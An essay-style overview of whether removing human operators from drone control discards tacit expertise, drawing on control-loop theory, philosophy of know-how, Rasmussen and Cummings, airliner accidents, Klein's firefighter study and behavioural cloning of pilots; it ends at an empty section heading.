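# Tacit knowledge and the removal of human operators from drone control

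## Drone operators, control loops and tacit knowledge

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote operator on the ground flies or directs it using a screen, doing some of a pilot's work. Armed forces use drones for surveillance and strikes, and companies use them to inspect power lines, survey land and deliver parcels. In both military and civil use, software has taken over more and more of the flying, partly because of staffing. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, while the Pentagon wanted one person to control several aircraft at once. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, expects a similar change in civil flying, and its *Whitepaper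 on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) describes operators who each manage a fleet.

Experienced operators, however, fly using knowledge that they cannot fully state as facts or rules. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Some people argue that removing operators discards it, and that the loss will do the most harm in situations nobody planned for. Others reply that machines can learn it, or that a well-designed aircraft does not need it. The debate uses terms from control engineering, philosophy and psychology, which are easier to follow through the example of a single flight.

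Suppose a delivery drone is coming down in gusty rain over a yard behind a warehouse, to lower a parcel on a line. Builders have put up a crane since the yard was last surveyed for the drone's map. Real delivery drones have hit cranes.

### The three control loops

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with a target, acting on the difference and measuring again. Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as three such loops, one inside another. The innermost is motion control, which keeps the aircraft stable from moment to moment and, in the yard, has to deal with the gusts. The next is navigation, which involves following waypoints, arriving on time, and avoiding forbidden areas and obstacles such as the crane. The outermost is mission and payload management, in which someone or something has to judge from incoming information whether the flight is still achieving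 its purpose. A fourth loop, health monitoring, runs alongside these and tracks the state of the battery, motors and sensors. People attend to it only now and then, and tend to forget it when they are busy.

The loops are nested because the outer ones depend on the inner ones. If motion control fails, navigation and the mission fail too, since an operator cannot choose a better drop point for a tumbling aircraft. Flying by hand also takes up most of an operator's attention, leaving little for the outer loops. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous Predator crashes on crews who were overloaded or attended to the wrong loop.

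Software already runs the inner control loops. The grades of autonomy in RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* progress from flight stabilisation to holding height and position, and then to flights along a preloaded plan that the drone can adjust slightly to avoid objects it has detected. On a delivery flight of that sort, software does all of the motion control and, in ordinary conditions, all of the navigation, though it may not detect a steel cable in the rain. It is less clear whether software can run the mission loop. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought that the loop's demands for judgement, experience and abstract reasoning were generally beyond automation, but they were assessing the software of that time.

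An experienced operator watching the approach on a screen might notice the following.

| Observation | Loop it affects |
|---|---|
| The drone leans hard, then snaps level, more sharply than the forecast wind would explain. Gusts are probably curling round the corner of the warehouse. | Motion control: the motors may run short of thrust to hold position |
| The picture has gone soft and the height reading jumps, as if rain is collecting on the sensors. | Health monitoring, and through it navigation |
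| A crane's arm reaches over the yard. There will be a cable under it, too thin to see. | Navigation: the way down is no longer clear |
| The arm is turning against the wind, so somebody is working it. | Navigation: the obstacle is going to move |
| People in helmets are standing where the parcel should land. | Mission: wait, deliver elsewhere or go home |

None of this requires the operator to touch the controls. When software holds the aircraft steady, the operator contributes mostly by noticing things, and a single glance can inform several control loops.

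### In, on and out of the loop

A person *in the loop* makes each control decision. A person *on the loop* watches while software makes the decisions, and can step in. A person *out of the loop* can neither make decisions nor step in during the flight. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (2024) uses the term "autonomous aircraft" only for this last arrangement, defining it as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". Many drones that people call autonomous do allow a pilot to intervene.

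The operator's position in the control loop can differ between functions on the same flight. JARUS grades each function from 0 to 5, and EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* applies the scale to airspeed. At level 0 the pilot moves the throttle with no airspeed reading. Level 1 adds the reading and its limits. At level 2 the pilot commands a speed and the machine sets the throttle, and at level 3 the machine chooses the speed while the pilot monitors it. At level 4 the machine alerts the pilot only when the speed breaches a limit, and at level 5 nobody expects a pilot to monitor or intervene. Level 4 fits the usual labels badly because the pilot must be available but need not be watching. Whether such a pilot is on the loop in any useful sense depends on how quickly they can work out what is happening after an alert.

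Most operators of modern drones exercise *supervisory control*, giving the aircraft goals or waypoints and monitoring it while software does the flying. Cummings and colleagues distinguish management by consent, in which the software proposes an action and waits for approval, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The US Army's Patriot missile system was operating by exception in Iraq when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators were on the loop throughout, but they had about 15 seconds to object, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training.

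Supervisory control is attractive because it lets one person handle more aircraft. In experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, an operator could direct up to twelve Tomahawk cruise missiles when software ran everything except the mission loop. The estimate was five for armed drones attacking air defences, which is a busier task.

All of this assumes a working radio or satellite connection between operator and aircraft. Losing that connection is called *lost link*. The US aviation regulator's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (FAA, 2025) distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries its status back. An operator who has lost only the uplink can watch the drone drift towards the crane but can't steer it away. The aircraft then follows a procedure that its makers or operators programmed beforehand, and if nobody can re-establish the link,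 the procedure has to end the flight. So even a drone designed to keep a person in the control loop will sometimes fly without one.

### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

The idea that a skilled person knows more than a manual can hold owes much to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that certain things are true. Similarly, a novice drone operator could memorise the rule "keep clear of cranes" and still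 fly into a crane's cable.

Philosophers still argue about whether know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the replies of the "intellectualists", who hold that it is. They deny, for instance, that people must contemplate a fact before using it. People leave a room without reflecting that doorknobs turn, and if the intellectualists are right about this, the regress never starts. They have more trouble with the case of a pupil whose swimming instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil now knows the fact but still cannot swim. The usual answer is that a real swimmer knows the same fact in a practical way, which one of these philosophers, Pavese, compares to a computer program that breaks a task into steps the system can already execute.

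The dispute between Ryle and the intellectualists is of limited help with drones. If the intellectualists are right, an operator's skill consists of knowing facts, but in a form that nobody can simply copy into a manual. If Ryle is right, the skill may still be open to analysis. He allowed that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but argued that someone can know this explanation and still lack the skill.

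Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the subject its slogan: "we can know more than we can tell." His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, is that a person can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. The same essay points out that the slogan could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at once or that they could never tell some of it. Anyone who hopes to *codify* an operator's knowledge needs to know which meaning applies. To codify knowledge is to put it into a form, such as rules, code or training data, that another person or a machine can use without its holder.

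In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins dealt with the ambiguity by splitting tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken only by circumstance, because someone is keeping a secret or nobody thinks to mention it. The operator who flies this route every day may know that lorries have been bringing steel to the yard all week, but nobody who maintains the map has asked. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. For a remote operator it consists largely of trained eyes and thumbs, since someone sitting on the ground cannot feel the drone tilt in a gust. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) reports that Collins locates it in society itself, with individuals drawing on it like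 parasites. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. In the yard, the equivalent is judging how close to people at work one may decently lower a parcel, and whether a man waving his arms means "over here" or "go away".

Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee", which he says is not a prophecy. He also observes that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, which makes it hard to tell from operators' testimony which kind they are using. A pilot who says "you just know when to go around" may be reporting a deep bodily skill, or a fact about the yard that could be written down in a sentence or two.

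The best objection to Collins also comes from cycling. Polanyi wrote that a rider moving at speed *v* and leaning by an angle *α* should stay upright by steering a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. No human rides by this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, and Collins infers that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he has confused the task with the knowledge of it. A robot's ability reveals something about cycling, but the cyclist's knowledge remains as tacit as before. The objection seems right, and it applies to drones. An autopilot that holds a drone still in a gust proves that software can do the task. Different evidence is needed to tell whether anyone has captured what human pilots know or the aircraft can do without that knowledge.

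### Skills, rules and reasoning

Psychology offers a more practical division. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was concerned with the operators of industrial plants. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels of behaviour.

*Skill-based* behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as when an operator's thumbs correct for a gust. People cannot describe how they do this or what information they use. The senses are too slow to correct a fast movement while it is under way, so much of the control is anticipation. Rasmussen cites an experiment in which people tracking a regular oscillation stopped correcting errors and began to generate the pattern themselves somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a stored procedure for a familiar situation, and people can report the rule, such as "if the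 height reading jumps, climb and wait". *Knowledge-based* behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits the situation. The person states a goal, builds a mental model of how things work, and tests possible plans against it.

The same reading, such as the angle at which the drone leans, can be used at every level. It is what Rasmussen calls a signal when the operator responds to it continuously without thinking, and a sign when a certain angle triggers the rule to abandon the approach. It becomes a symbol when the operator reasons from it: the drone is leaning into a wind that the warehouse should be blocking, so the air must be swirling back off the wall. *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) explains that the psychologist James Reason assigned slips and lapses to the skill-based level, and separate kinds of mistake to the use of rules and to reasoning. The same crash could result from a slip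 of the thumb, a crane procedure applied to a lamp post or a wrong theory of the wind.

Cummings and colleagues map this scheme onto the control loops, with skill-based behaviour in motion control and knowledge-based behaviour in the mission loop. Cummings later added a fourth level, expertise. Rasmussen's term "knowledge-based" can mislead, because it refers to explicit reasoning, the least tacit of his three levels. The knowledge that people cannot describe is mostly skill-based and developed through practice in familiar conditions. Anyone who claims that tacit knowledge saves aircraft in unfamiliar conditions therefore needs to explain how. One possible explanation is that experienced operators notice sooner that something is wrong and that the usual rule no longer fits. Another comes from Rasmussen, who attributes the flexibility of skilled people to their large stock of automatic routines,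 which they can recombine to suit the occasion.

### Rare events and unimagined events

"Unexpected" can mean two things. Some events are rare, but the designers listed them and prepared a response. Lost link is the standard example. It may surprise the operator, but the aircraft has a procedure for it. Designers can also deal with a listed event by setting *operating limits*, which are the weather, places and tasks for which they have designed an autonomous aircraft and regulators have approved it. For example, a limit on gust strength keeps the drone on the ground when gusts exceed it.

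Other events were never listed because nobody imagined them. In this dispute, a *novel condition* is a situation that the designers did not anticipate or that the training data did not contain. Rasmussen illustrates the difficulty with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One of the operators told Congress that the instruments suited the accidents the designers had foreseen, and that outside those bounds they could lead a person to "make wrong inferences". He had read a high level on one gauge as too much water in the system, because the emergency procedure had taught him to. A colleague described how the crew kept looking for the right procedure when nobody had written one. The crew were trained and fully in the loop, but they kept to their rules when they needed to reason. Having a human in the loop makes an intelligent response to an unimagined event possible but does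 not guarantee it.

Engineers have described the contrast between people and software more hopefully. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), the organisers assumed that humans are good at recognising subtle problems and at devising new reactions to unforeseeable events. Bill Kaliardos of the FAA said there that full automation was probably not feasible in the foreseeable future, because people lacked the experience to automate circumstances that are "unknown and unknowable". Neither statement came with data. Kaliardos also said that more experience would help designers to define what is good enough. This implies that the list of circumstances they test for can grow, since every manufacturer tests for a previously unimagined accident once it has been investigated.

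Whether an event is on the list has little to do with how often it happens. Cranes are common in growing cities, but a careless design team could still forget them. A competent team would list "obstacle missing from the map", fit a sensor and program the drone to stop short, so the crane alone is probably no novelty. The case is harder to classify when rain has degraded the sensor that should find the cable, gusts are pushing the drone about while it waits, and the crane's load has begun to swing. Each problem may be on the list, with a response that works when it happens alone, but waiting for a clearer reading is a poor response when the load is swinging closer. A broader instruction, such as leaving whenever the drone cannot confirm that the air around it is clear, would cover this case even if nobody had pictured it, though some parcels would go undelivered.

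## The view that removing operators discards expertise

The argument for keeping operators in the loop has no single author. Psychologists, engineers and safety researchers have each supplied part of it, often while writing about something other than drones. The parts fit together like this:

1. Remote operators have knowledge that helps them in situations nobody foresaw.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and nobody can codify it.
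3. An aircraft's software contains only what people have codified or what it has learned from data.
4. Removing operators from the control loop therefore removes this knowledge from the flight, and the loss will do most harm in novel conditions.

Two NASA researchers, Holbrook and Null (2023), come closest to stating this view in full, though they were writing about airliners. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, they complain that designers know a great deal about pilots' mistakes but very little about what pilots do right. They argue that removing people removes "the only demonstrated reliable source of safety-producing behavior" before anyone understands it. They had in mind companies such as Uber, which argued in 2016 that air taxis should become pilotless as quickly as possible because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths.

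Their case rests on two figures: investigators implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but pilots also deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights. An earlier NASA report, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues' *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), puts the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at two in ten million. At those rates, ten million flights would include about two fatal accidents and two million flights on which a crew handled a malfunction. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many of the two million flights would have ended badly without the crew, or how often the crew did more than follow a checklist, which software could also follow.

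In interviews for the 2019 report, airline pilots and tower controllers described many ways of anticipating trouble that drew on experience. Holbrook and colleagues found no method in use for systematically recording them, and pilots rarely report them because they regard adapting as part of the job. The report also cites an analysis of more than ten million arrivals at American airports, in which only 12.4% of flights kept fully to the published path. Pilots evidently do a good deal that the procedures leave out, though the data don't show why.

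This NASA version is more modest than the numbered one. Holbrook and colleagues say that nobody has yet captured what pilots contribute, but they do not claim that it is impossible to codify. They expect that understanding it would help engineers build machines that do the same.

### Cummings's fourth level

Most of the theory behind this view comes from Cummings, the engineer whose team described drone control as nested loops. Her *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) is a short article for engineers on how to divide jobs between computers and people. She writes that many control engineers see the human as "a mere disturbance in the system", and she wanted to give them a better way to divide the work.

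She starts from Rasmussen's three levels (skills, rules and reasoning) and adds a fourth, expertise. People can become knowledgeable by repeating a task, but in her account they become experts only by using their knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many system failures in the same number of hours. Experts use judgement and intuition to assess a situation quickly, without working through every possible plan.

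This addition matters to the argument about drones because Cummings puts intuition at the top of the scheme, where conditions are least familiar. Rasmussen's version ends with explicit reasoning.

She also adds a second axis, uncertainty. A situation is uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, usually because information is missing or degraded. The cause may lie outside the system, such as birds near an airport, or inside it, such as a failing sensor, an erratic operator or an algorithm with a random element. Uncertainty tends to rise with the level of behaviour, and people's advantage over computers rises with uncertainty. She bases her advice on what to automate on this pattern.

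| Behaviour | Cummings's advice | An example from her article |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Best candidate for automation, if sensors reliably report the state of the system and its errors | Holding heading, height and airspeed |
| Rules | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested | Planning a route |
| Knowledge-based reasoning | Use software to organise, filter and combine data | Choosing between a river and a runway |
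| Expertise | Human reasoning is superior, with software as a teammate | A pilot who has handled many different failures |

Whether a task can be automated depends heavily on the "if" clauses. Driving is mostly skill, but it was hard to automate in 2014 because cameras and their software coped badly with rain and clutter. Route planning follows rules, but a planner without data on an accident ahead will send people towards it. Cummings's contribution to the third premise is her argument that such algorithms are brittle because they account only for the measurable variables that designers thought important.

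Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, applied the scheme to drones. She rated drone navigation as relatively easy to automate because there are few obstacles in the sky and the sensors are mature. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can land itself after losing its link, which she classed as rule-based behaviour, but nobody had shown that it could reason through every situation it might meet. She thought no existing autonomous drone could establish from its camera images that it had found a particular person and that a weapon would kill only that person. A year later, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she said that humans must be in the loop whenever uncertainty is likely.

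Cummings offers little data for the upper half of her table. She cites an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50% better when the operator coached the automation than when it was left alone. At the workshop she described a small trial with an Army drone, in which supervisory control helped under normal circumstances and slowed people down during a simulated accident, though it did no worse than manual control. Both results support having an operator who sets goals and corrects the software. Neither study isolates the effect of tacit knowledge or supports flying by hand, which Cummings would gladly leave to the autopilot.

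### Two airliners in 2009

Cummings illustrates her scheme with two accidents to crewed aircraft. In one, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Cummings treats his choice of the river as knowledge-based reasoning, in which he used a mental model of the aircraft and its surroundings to quickly simulate what would happen.

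The written checklist was little help to Sullenberger. The NTSB (2025), the American board that investigates transport accidents, reports that Airbus had designed its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, because airliners mostly fly at high altitude. Airbus had not considered writing one for low altitude. US Airways began its simulator exercise at 25,000 feet and always let the crew restart an engine. Sullenberger and his first officer ran out of time partway through the first of the checklist's three parts.

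It is less clear that the knowledge he used was tacit. He clearly explained his reasons to investigators. Turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", he said, because if he fell short of the runway he would have had nowhere else to land. Only the river was "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough". The tacit part may have been how quickly he judged that the airport was out of reach. He also said that he and his first officer had to work "almost intuitively", with no time to discuss each step.

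Investigators later tested in a simulator whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately landed safely in eight of 15 usable runs, although they knew the failure was coming. In one run the pilot waited 35 seconds, roughly the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and decide, and did not reach a runway. A computer that recognised the failure at once might have got the aircraft back. But those were poor odds over a city, and the board concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. Deciding not to take such a risk is the kind of judgement Cummings has in mind, though a program could in principle compare the odds as well.

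Sullenberger relied partly on software. According to the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), he improved the outcome by immediately starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although the checklist put this step much later. The power kept the flight-control software in its normal mode, which prevents a stall. That protection mattered because he then had trouble holding his intended airspeed, partly because of stress and workload, and hit the water hard. The same software also weakened his nose-up commands in the last 100 feet. The board thought a checklist for low altitude would have helped, so at least some of what he worked out for himself could have been written down beforehand.

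The other flight was Air France 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the electronic flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as designed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes French investigators, who blamed a chain of events that included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". All 228 people on board died.

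Cummings argues that the pilots could not cope with the uncertainty because they had not gained the right knowledge or expertise. The investigators' findings fit this explanation. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports that the copilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude and probably never understood what was happening. They announced that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that covered it. The industry already knew about the icing but had misunderstood it.

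Supporters of the argument can point out that the automation disengaged when its data failed, and that someone then needed knowledge that was not built into it. The people in the cockpit lacked that knowledge, so having people in the loop was not enough, as at Three Mile Island.

Cummings also relies too heavily on outcomes when she attributes the Hudson landing to the captain's good judgement and the Atlantic crash to the copilots' lack of expertise. Her own definition suggests a fairer test, which is to count the different failures each pilot had handled before the emergency and see whether that count predicts success across many emergencies rather than two.

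### How experts recognise a situation

The psychologist Gary Klein offers an account of how intuition might work. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years in the job, about difficult fires they had commanded. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed at each point and what else he could have done. They identified 156 decision points, and at 132 of them the officers had decided in under a minute.

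Most of the commanders denied having made decisions at all, although standard theories of decision making predicted that they would compare options. At 127 of the decision points, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what that type called for. They had weighed options at 18, and at 11 they had faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. Klein and colleagues call the usual process *recognition-primed decision making*. The commander draws on experience to think of a plausible course of action, and looks for another only if that one seems likely to fail.

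One of their cases shows how recognition could help with a surprise. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the main fire, at the back, but the water did little. He noticed the house getting very hot and very quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had registered that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

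This is probably the best example for the view that operators' expertise matters in novel conditions. The officer knew something was wrong before he knew what it was, and he could not say how he knew. A drone operator who brings an aircraft home because the picture "looks odd" may be doing the same. But such cases were rare. Only three of the 156 decisions depended on a mismatch of this kind, even though the researchers had chosen unusual fires.

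Another fire in the study, a blaze at a pumping station that lasted almost a week, fits the argument less well. Nothing in the local firefighters' experience resembled it. They relied on recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. At the other 12, they mostly talked over what to do, sometimes for hours. Recognition seems to work for events that would astonish an outsider but are of a kind the expert knows. When a situation is strange to everybody, the expert has to reason slowly like anyone else, and an operator rarely has time for that when a drone is falling.

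The study has limits, some of which it acknowledges. It relies on the officers' memories, and when an officer could see no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. They did not score the officers' decisions against those of novices, so the study describes how experts decide but does not measure how much better their decisions are. It also fits poorly with the idea that such knowledge cannot be codified. The US Army paid for the work, and the foreword expresses the hope that experts' knowledge, once properly obtained and codified, would form the basis of decision aids. If expertise is largely pattern matching, it is closer to what machine learning does than the careful weighing of options would be.

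The phrase "non-codified knowledge" came into this discussion later, with *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024). In it, Irons, Cooper and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding when AI should do a job alone, support a person or work back and forth with one. One criterion is whether the job depends on experts' tacit or experiential knowledge. They credit Cummings's 2014 article with the advice to keep people involved in such jobs. Cummings was writing about judgement under uncertainty and what computers could not yet do. The paraphrase is fair, but it shifts the claim to the form the knowledge takes. Irons and colleagues say this knowledge is difficult for "rules-based" AI, which leaves open what software that learns from examples could do with it. They tried the criteria on genome annotation, biological collections and protein crystallisation,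 so their paper adds no evidence about aircraft.

### What experts leave out

The evidence that experts cannot explain themselves is often a single figure from surgery, that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe their work. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids. The tenth went through *cognitive task analysis*, a structured interview that takes an expert through a task and probes each judgement. Surgeons who worked unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The comparison rests on that one interview, whose result an eleventh surgeon approved.

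Two similar studies roughly agree. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck. They left out 73% of the decision steps, but there were only five such steps, so the figure is less precise than it sounds. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. All three were known as outstanding teachers and had been told to think aloud as thoroughly as they could, but they voiced only 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

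The finding is fairly consistent, but the samples are tiny and the research teams overlap. None of the three studies involved pilots or drone operators, so applying the finding to them is a guess. Remote operators may well leave out as much as surgeons do when describing their work, since both have practised until they no longer attend to the details.

A bigger difficulty is that the percentage counts only knowledge that experts have put into words. Sullivan and colleagues built their list of decisions by interviewing the same three surgeons whose teaching they then scored, so every "omitted" decision was one that an expert had described when asked the right question. In the airway study, prompting raised the share of steps that surgeons described from 44% to 66%. In Collins's terms, much of the missing knowledge was relational, unspoken only because nobody had drawn it out. The 70% figure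 shows that experts' unprompted accounts are poor, but it does not measure how much of their knowledge is impossible to codify. If anything, it suggests that patient interviewing recovers a good deal.

Even patient interviewing of experts leaves a gap. One item on the colonoscopy list reads "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". A trainee who memorises that line knows there is a decision to make but not how hard to push. The trainee is in the same position as Ryle's chess pupil, except that a mistake can injure someone.

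The method is also expensive. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. A company that removes operators to save on wages may never pay for that work, and would then lose knowledge that could have been codified. This worry about drones seems more realistic than the claim that codifying is impossible, and it doesn't depend on a theory of the mind.

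### Which drone knowledge is hardest to codify

Nobody seems to have ranked drone operators' knowledge by how hard it is to codify. The order below, from easiest to hardest, is an inference from Cummings's levels and Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. The order of the middle rows could differ for a particular aircraft.

| Knowledge | Example | How far it can be codified |
|---|---|---|
| Control feel | The operator's thumbs correct for a gust before the drone has tilted far. | Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the error, and autopilots already correct it faster than people can. |
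| Reading weather and terrain | Whitecaps on the far half of a lake give warning of wind beyond the headland. | Maps and forecasts hold much of it. Local signs require a camera and many recorded examples. |
| Noticing that a sensor is wrong | The position reading stays still while the ground slides across the picture. | Software can compare sensors with one another. It is harder when several fail together, or when the next step depends on which one to believe. |
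| Knowing the purpose of the mission | The parcel contains insulin, so a rough landing in the next field is better than flying home. | Anyone can state the purpose. Nobody can list every trade-off that follows from it. |
| Knowing how other people will react | A boy at the edge of the yard is about to run for the parcel. | It depends on intentions and local habits, which change as people get used to drones. |

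The first and last rows have the strongest support. For the first, Cummings describes keeping an aircraft stable as a feedback problem that computers solve better than people, who take about half a second to act on what they see. For the last, she observed in 2017 that drivers easily guess what other drivers will do, while a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do the same. Her 2014 example was a driverless car that has to obey a traffic officer's hand signals. The row on sensors describes roughly what happened on Flight 447.

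How hard a skill is to codify has little to do with how hard it is to describe. Operators cannot describe what their thumbs are doing, yet engineers automated that part first. An operator can explain in one sentence what the flight is for, but that sentence will not settle whether to land in a field with horses in it. We therefore cannot conclude that software cannot have a skill just because operators cannot describe it. The argument that removing operators discards expertise is strongest for someone who understands the flight's purpose and the people involved, and that person could do the job by supervising.

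### Hard to state but possible to learn

Much of what operators know is hard to turn into written rules, but modern software can also learn from recorded examples. Imitation learning, for instance, trains a controller to reproduce what skilled people did in recorded situations, without anyone having to explain their actions. Since training data also counts as codified knowledge, the second premise is the much stronger claim that no collection of recorded flights would contain what the operators knew. Evidence that people struggle to explain what they know does not establish that claim.

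Klein's officer could not explain why he gave the order to leave the burning house. Instruments could have recorded the rising heat, the silence, the water's lack of effect and the order itself, but they could not have supplied a thousand similar cases. The better objection to learning from data is therefore that examples are scarce in novel conditions, and it would be just as strong if operators could explain everything they do. It also applies to people, up to a point. The officer may never have seen a basement fire behave like that, but he had seen enough ordinary fires to notice that this one was different. Whether software trained on ordinary flights can do the same needs to be tested by experiment.

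In 2014 Cummings doubted that a computer could detect an event it had never seen before, or one slightly different from those it had seen. She called learning from unlabelled images "still quite immature", citing a 2012 program that she said recognised cats with only 15.8% accuracy. In 2017 she described the same result as 15.8% accuracy across some 22,000 categories of object. Random guessing among that many categories would be right about 0.005% of the time, so the program was much more impressive than her first description implied.

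Those remarks are about the machine learning of their day. Software now recognises objects and works through unfamiliar problems far better than anything she was describing. She had written that true expertise lay outside the realm of computers "for now", and her table is not good evidence of what computers cannot do in 2026. Her point about brittleness is less dated. At the 2018 workshop she showed how a few pieces of tape could cause a computer-vision system to misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, though a person would still have recognised it. Better average performance does not by itself rule out errors like that, and an operator who makes different errors from the software might catch some of them.

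The conclusion also does not strictly follow. Operators removed from the control loop can still work for the company, where they can choose routes, set the gust limit and tell the engineers which yards have cranes. The company loses what a person would have noticed during the flight, such as the boy starting to run. That loss makes the aircraft less safe only if it has no other way of coping, such as climbing away whenever anyone comes near.

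## The view that machines can acquire the expertise

Many machine-learning researchers would argue that what operators know can be codified. A pilot who cannot explain a skill still displays it in flight. Engineers can train software on recordings of those flights, or they can let it develop its own skill through practice, without a pilot's example. Both methods have produced controllers that outfly expert humans at particular tasks.

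### Copying pilots from their flight logs

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, was one of the main advocates of having machines copy experts' skills. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) accepted that people with real-time control skills ordinarily cannot communicate them, but did not think this mattered much. They argued that, given enough recordings of the situations a trained expert faced and how he responded, a program could construct rules that reproduced the expert's behaviour. They called these programs "clones". The first ones balanced a pole, and later ones flew an aircraft in a simulator.

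The work on flying began with *Learning to Fly* (1992), in which Claude Sammut, Michie and two colleagues altered a flight simulator to log the actions of the person flying it. They gave the log to an induction program, which searches examples for rules that fit them, and it produced decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of questions about the instrument readings that ends in a control setting. For instance, if the aircraft is low and the nose is dropping, the setting might be to pull the stick back a little. The team turned the trees into autopilot code and ran the simulator again with nobody at the controls.

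The pilots did not write these rules and might not have recognised them, but the rules existed as text and controlled the aircraft. As with Collins's cycling robot, this does not prove that the pilots' knowledge consisted of these rules, because a clone only has to match what a pilot did on the logged flights.

The early clones were fragile, probably in part because they copied a pilot's reactions without the aims behind them. In 2003, *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, by Isaac and Sammut, addressed this with a program that learned which goals the pilot was setting and, separately, the control movements that achieved them. The program could then reuse those manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new manoeuvres. Isaac and Sammut also had to correct for the pilot's reaction time and his habit of anticipating the next goal. A pilot who pulls back is responding to a reading from a fraction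 of a second earlier, or preparing for a turn that has not begun, so a program that pairs the action with the current reading misidentifies what prompted it.

Morales and Sammut soon made the program less dependent on the pilot in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*. They used human flights to find useful actions, which the program then explored on its own.

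### Helicopter aerobatics

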